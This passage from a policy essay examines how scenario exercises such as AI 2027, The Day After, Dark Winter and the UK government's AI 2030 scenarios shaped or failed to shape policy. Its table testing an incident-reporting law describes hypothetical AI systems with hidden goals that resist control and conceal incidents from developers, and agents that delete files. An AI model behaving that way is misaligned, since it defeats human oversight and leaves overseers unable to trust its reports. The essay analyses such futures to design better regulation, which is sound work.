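But the probabilities of harmless paths also add up. A scenario describes one or two futures, so someone has to estimate separately what share of the others end badly. The reply also doesn't support a measure that only makes sense late in one story. For example, *AI 2040* proposes building data centres where a rival's army can seize them, which would make sense in few futures.

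Marcus is right that the future probably won't unfold as the scenario describes. The same is true of any equally detailed story in which AI turns out to be harmless, so the scenario's improbability alone is not a reason for or against regulation.

### What forecasting can offer a government

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ways of forecasting AGI for the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers checked it. The researchers concluded that the methods are immature. Few forecasts have reached their dates, so there is little evidence of which forecasters are reliable. AI systems often max out a leading benchmark within two years, and hardly anyone independently checks the models that influence governments.

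Forecast dates vary widely. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s when Sarma and colleagues wrote. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of human labour at 2116. Rewording a question can move the answer by ten to 15 years. The researchers answered in 2023, so their forecasts are also old for this field.

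For these reasons Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, without planning around a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review also recommends triggers, which are observable events that make a government reconsider its plans. Suggested triggers include AI completing software projects that last several weeks by itself and AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

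A legislature could use the same idea in a statute by having stricter duties begin when a company passes a threshold rather than in a particular year. The law would then still work if forecasts got the timing wrong. It would need reliable data from inside the companies, which is another reason to pass transparency rules first. SB 53's computing threshold is a simple version of this, although computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

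Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, applied a similar standard to the forecast of November 2026. He put the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at slightly below even. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it would fail if they come that late. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection meet that standard, but a six-month emergency pause might end before the danger arrived.

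### Has a missed date cost any measure support?

Marcus named no bill, rule or enforcement action that had lost support because the estimates moved later, and the measures most closely tied to future risk kept advancing. New York enacted the RAISE Act weeks after Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2030, and finished amending it after the headlines about the later estimates. Reports on how the act was weakened attribute the changes to lobbying and do not mention *AI 2027*.

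A Senate subcommittee still invited Kokotajlo to testify in September 2026, even though his estimate of when AI research would be automated was by then later than the date in the scenario.

Krishnan is the clearest case of an official who felt misled, but he worked for an administration that already opposed most AI regulation, so he had little support to withdraw. The anonymous House Democrat who distrusted Jacob Coxon's warning is closer to what critics fear, but even that lawmaker backed a special committee on AI.

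This is limited reassurance, because an aide who stops reading a group's memos leaves no public record, and a legislator who votes against a bill rarely says that an old forecast was the reason. The slip was also brief, as the estimates had started to move earlier again by April 2026, before most legislators had a chance to vote on AI.

The next test will be harder, because the authors now think automated AI research will *probably* arrive in 2027, a stronger claim than calling 2027 the most likely year for AGI. Democrats take control of Congress that January, so members may be voting on AI bills as the deadline approaches. If the year ends without automated research, critics will have a better case than they had in 2025, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed development. If they have, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown worked.

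## What scenario exercises did for nuclear, pandemic and AI policy

*AI 2027* is less than two years old, so nobody can yet judge its long-term effect on policy. Researchers have had much longer to study a 1983 television film about nuclear war and a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. Both reached the top of the American government, and admirers credit both with changing its policies.

### *The Day After*

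The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. In the film, a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City, and survivors in the surrounding area die slowly of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched, a record for a television film (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*). Many were already afraid; in a poll two years earlier, three-quarters of Americans had expected nuclear war within a few years.

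Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, treated the film as free advertising. They obtained copies in advance, organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. Conservatives who supported nuclear deterrence also expected it to change minds, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) tested these expectations with random national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. It also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about weapons or nuclear war, and no new movement formed. The one surprising change was that people rallied round President Reagan, whose officials had worried about the film.

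As many as eight in ten Americans already favoured a nuclear freeze in 1982, so support had little room to grow. A survey on a single evening can also miss slower changes. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, asking how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent it. They reported that news coverage of the opinion polls had been misleading.

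In one comparison of students, those who watched the film felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while those who did not watch became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Most similar studies found no such difference, and students who chose to watch may have differed from those who didn't. The film may have made some people think harder about nuclear war, but the national surveys found no shift in the policies people wanted.

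Two families on a television news programme both thought the film opposed deterrence. The family that supported deterrence called it propaganda, and the family that supported a nuclear freeze hoped it would wake people up. Overpeck concludes that most viewers interpreted the film through their existing politics or treated it as fiction.

### What the film did to Reagan

Claims that the film changed history depend mostly on its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, links the film to "Reagan's Reversal", the president's turn from confrontation towards arms control, and says the film and its aftermath made the world safer than it had been for decades. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, says it almost surely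 helped end the Cold War sooner.

The rest of the diary entry, which neither writer quotes, makes the claim look weaker. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes a longer version, in which Reagan's reaction was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure nuclear war never happened. That was already his policy, and two days after the broadcast he told reporters that the film contained nothing new and that his administration was already doing what it could to prevent such a war.

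Reagan also went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe, and the two superpowers did not resume arms talks for more than a year. Overpeck found that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. According to Reagan's memoirs, he sped up research into the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. But he had announced the project in March 1983, months before he saw the film, and it was not what the freeze campaigners had hoped for.

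Other events that autumn could have made Reagan more cautious. In September the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. The diary strongly suggests that the film upset him, but it is weak evidence that the film changed a decision. A film about AI might have even less effect on the public because, as Trippenbach and colleagues pointed out, viewers in 1983 already knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

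### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of former officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to simulate running the country during a smallpox epidemic. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* lists the players. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating played himself. David Gergen played the national security adviser. As Reagan's communications director, he had complained that *The Day After* would leave viewers feeling hopeless.

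The exercise simulated three meetings of the National Security Council. In the first, the players learned of a smallpox case in Oklahoma City. They watched mock news reports, argued about quarantine and had to decide who should get the vaccine, because the country had about 12 million doses for 280 million people. Within 13 imaginary days the disease had spread to 25 states and 15 other countries. One of the designers, Tara O'Toole of Johns Hopkins University, later estimated that the epidemic would eventually infect 3 million people and kill 1 million.

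The designers wanted to shock influential people, according to Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that O'Toole later joined. At first, few people heard about the exercise, and most of those who did were not very alarmed. That changed after the 11 September attacks. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes and asked for a briefing. Within a week of the briefing, the government ordered new smallpox vaccine, and the country eventually had 300 million doses.

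The link between Dark Winter and a government decision is much closer than for *The Day After*. The vice president saw a particular shortage, and the government then bought more of what was short. But Pitt Med gives only the order of events, which does not prove that the briefing caused the purchase. The Center for Health Security mentions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently ordered 40 million vaccine doses, so officials had already begun to increase the supply.

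The attacks of September 2001, and the deadly anthrax letters that followed, could also explain the purchase. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* credits these events with turning preparedness from a marginal political issue into a central one. Federal health spending on preparing for bioterrorism rose from $305 million to $2.98 billion in a year. Dark Winter took place nearly three months before the attacks and apparently had little influence on policy in that time. Its main effect was probably to show a frightened government something specific to buy.

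Fiction may have played a similar part earlier. In 1998 President Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism and then pushed for a national stockpile of medicines, which was set up before the Dark Winter exercise.

### From buying vaccine to using it

As well as stockpiling smallpox vaccine, the government decided to vaccinate people before any emergency. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) traces how the plan grew. In June 2002 the government's expert committee on immunisation recommended vaccinating only specialised response teams, which its chairman estimated at up to 20,000 people. By October the target was 500,000. In December President Bush announced that up to 10 million health and emergency workers would follow, and that members of the public who insisted could eventually get a new vaccine.

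Cheney reportedly favoured widespread vaccination, but it is unclear whether Dark Winter led to the larger plan. The Institute of Medicine found little information about how the most senior officials reached their decision. The director of the CDC publicly gave the prospect of war as the reason, and officials suspected Iraq of having smallpox. D. A. Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre that helped to design Dark Winter, opposed widespread vaccination because the vaccine could cause serious harm.

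His worry was justified. In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, Meltzer (2003) calculated for the CDC that an ordinary American would be more likely to suffer serious harm from the vaccine than to catch smallpox, even if there were a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that began with 1,000 cases. Vaccination made sense for a health worker only if the chance of such an attack was above 1 in 1,000 and the worker's own chance of meeting an infectious patient was above 1 in 100.

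The government stopped after vaccinating about 500,000 military personnel and 40,000 health workers, because harmful reactions were relatively common, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. The health workers vaccinated were 8% of the initial civilian target. State and local health agencies had complained that the programme was using money meant for general preparedness. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* calls faster vaccine production prudent but the science behind vaccinating so many health workers "shaky at best".

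Critics also objected to the exercise's assumption about how many people each smallpox patient would infect. Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) reports researcher Milton Leitenberg's complaint that Dark Winter assumed ten, when the historical average was three. Fox News' *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated* cites CDC researchers who could not reliably show an average above two. The organisers pointed to European outbreaks in which one patient could infect 10 to 20 people, and to how few Americans were still immune.

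The difference grows quickly because each new patient infects others. If nobody intervenes, one case leads to 100,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection at ten per patient (10⁵), but only 243 at three per patient (3⁵). Someone who accepts the lower figure might still buy vaccine as insurance, but would find it much harder to justify vaccinating millions of healthy people in advance, because those people would bear the vaccine's risks even if no attack came.

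No smallpox attack came. The anthrax in the letters does not spread from person to person, and the next great pandemic was a natural or accidental coronavirus outbreak. In that sense, smallpox was the wrong threat to prepare for. But the organisers also found that American hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden wave of patients, a weakness that matters in any epidemic. It was easier for the government to buy a vaccine than to fix every hospital.

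### Why many exercises never reach a decision

Famous cases give a flattering picture of scenario exercises, because few people write about the ones that officials ignored. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 pieces of research and found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that enthusiasts claim. Only one study in the review measured whether organisations that used scenarios performed better. It found higher profits among companies that used them in two British industries, water supply and computer consulting, but successful companies may have more time for planning.

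Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who worked on that review at the agency, published their own article on scenario planning in public policy the same year. They found that governments mostly use scenarios early on, to identify issues and frame debate, and much less often to design or choose a policy.

The European Environment Agency gives several reasons why scenarios fail to influence decisions:

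- Managers may reject a scenario about a threat if they see no workable response to it.
- Long-term problems cut across departments, so no single official has both the responsibility and the power to act.
- Ministers care about short-term pressures, and a better method cannot change that.
- Participants may not agree on what the scenarios mean. In one Dutch project, they interpreted the basic framework in three contradictory ways, and the organisers published the results anyway.

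Dark Winter pointed to a specific remedy because its players faced a vaccine shortage that money could fix. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, offered no particular remedy, so nuclear freeze campaigners and Reagan's officials each proposed their own.

Scenario planners also tend to miss surprises. Before the attacks of 2001, a commission on American security examined 20 sets of scenarios and found that nearly all extended existing worries. Removing combinations that seem inconsistent can make this worse, because real events sometimes look inconsistent beforehand.

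Some scenario exercises have had more encouraging results. Managers at a California water agency changed their views on how to respond to climate change after scenario workshops. In the Netherlands, scenario studies are a fairly regular part of government and inform national water policy, according to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019). A regular process gives officials an established way to use the scenarios. Water policy also suits scenario planning because people have to decide how high to build a dyke decades before they know how high the sea will rise.

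### How Britain built its AI scenarios

Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five futures that officials wrote in a hurry for the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. They consulted more than 70 experts and chose five influential but unpredictable factors, which they called critical uncertainties:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and can use it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
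- how well countries cooperate

The team gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes with one another and removed combinations that did not make sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. In "AI Disappoints", for example, progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", people depend on systems so capable that nobody can test them fully.

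The team deliberately left out mostly pleasant futures, which would have given officials little to solve, but the scenarios covered more than extinction. The team recommended a few measures that looked useful in every future, and the first was to reduce bias in AI models. At least in this exercise, thinking about advanced AI led officials to consider a harm that already exists.

The 2026 edition treats job losses and the spread of AI as separate uncertainties, for a total of six, and scores each from 1 to 5. It also adds a more positive future called "Augmented Growth", in which the economy booms and people remain involved in most work. Even in "Slow Burn", which gets the lowest score for capability, AI systems write nearly all software. At the other end, "Take-Off" has much in common with *AI 2027*, including a close race between the US and China and AI systems with hidden goals. GO-Science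 gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

### Incident reporting in two futures

Officials stress-test a policy by asking whether it would still achieve its aim in each future. Suppose Parliament required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, the usual deadline in California's SB 53. The table shows how that law might work in Slow Burn and Take-Off. The descriptions of AI come from GO-Science, and the effects of the law are inferences from them.

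| | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | Useful but limited; it still needs people to step in from time to time | Better than experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, with hidden goals |
| Likely incidents | Agents delete files, or criminals take control of them | AI systems resist control while running critical services |
| Main gap in the law | Some businesses run their own copies of models, so the developer may never hear of an incident | The developer may not know what its AI has done, and 15 days may be far too long |
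| Practical obstacle | A market crash has left small firms short of money for paperwork | The US controls access to the leading systems |
| Useful change | Make businesses that use AI report too, with a simple form for small firms | Cover unreleased models, let inspectors examine records, and arrange access with the US |

The incident-reporting law is worth having in the Slow Burn scenario, because reports of ordinary failures would show hospitals and banks which products to avoid. In the Take-Off scenario, it might produce one early warning and no more after that, because a company cannot report an incident that its AI has concealed.

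Some changes would help in both futures. Inspectors could uncover a failure whether a struggling company or an AI had hidden it. Extending the duty to businesses that use AI would also reveal problems with critical services in Take-Off. Access to American companies matters much more in Take-Off, so Parliament could pass the law now and negotiate that access separately. A drafter who had read only about a superintelligence in one laboratory might have covered a few leading developers and forgotten the businesses that use their products.

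The exercise cannot show how much money to spend on each gap. An official who gives all five futures equal weight treats Take-Off as 20% likely, although GO-Science never gave that figure. A minister who thinks it is much more or less likely would set different priorities.

### A European set and its omissions

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, aims *The future of AI* partly at European policymakers. Its five scenarios have two endings each and vary mainly in whether AI speeds up AI research and whether one developer or many control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", progress stalls. In one ending, AI is cheap and useful. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads to criminals, who overwhelm small companies with automated attacks.

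The exercise began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research. Nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Checking small groups of answers for contradictions ruled out some combinations, and the rest were sorted into about ten types of future.

Some choices about which scenarios to include have consequences for policy. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to governments and wanted to keep the set small, not because it considered such futures unlikely. Someone who tested a ban on open models against these scenarios would therefore see too few of the drawbacks the ban might have. The Centre also excluded an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, because it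 doubted that governments would make AI a security priority unless AI research was automated.

The five scenarios were already going out of date by late 2026. "Plateau" assumes that progress levels off by then, which did not happen. An official who uses the set now should replace that assumption before testing a policy. A government that relies on scenarios has to keep paying people to update them.

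### Whether the AI exercises changed anything

GO-Science says that its 2023 scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them to test policies. That use could range from rewriting a bill to discussing one for an afternoon. Neither GO-Science nor the European think tank introduces its scenarios with an example of a government decision they changed. Advice to ministers is often confidential, so such a change may have happened without becoming public. But until a department publishes an example, the case that these exercises improved any AI law depends on the method sounding sensible.

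A department could collect better evidence fairly easily. Before a workshop, officials would write down the policy they intended to recommend and how confident they were in it. Afterwards, they would record any changes and which scenario had prompted them. A year later, someone could check whether the changes had survived negotiations with ministers and industry.

### Several futures or one vivid story

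A single story gets much more attention than a long official document with charts of six uncertainties, which few people outside government are likely to read. *The Day After* reached about 100 million people, and JD Vance mentioned *AI 2027* in an interview. But getting attention gives little control over how people respond. Reagan concluded from the film that he needed a deterrent, and Vance worried about losing to China if America paused.

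A set of futures is usually more balanced than a single one, because an official has to consider slow progress as well as disaster. The writers still decide what to leave out, as both AI sets show, and readers may remember only one or two frightening futures out of five. When the British team discussed its 2023 scenarios with members of the public, people found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

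A set of scenarios is more useful than a single story to an official drafting a near-term measure, because it can reveal that a deadline is too long or that a law covers the wrong companies. A single story can reveal some of these problems if its readers have to act within it. In Dark Winter, former officials had to distribute a limited supply of vaccine, so they discovered a shortage that a general warning about bioterrorism might not have revealed. An AI exercise could have ministers respond to an incident at a real type of company using only their existing legal powers, then repeat it in a future with slower AI progress. Any power they needed but lacked both times would be a good candidate for a bill.
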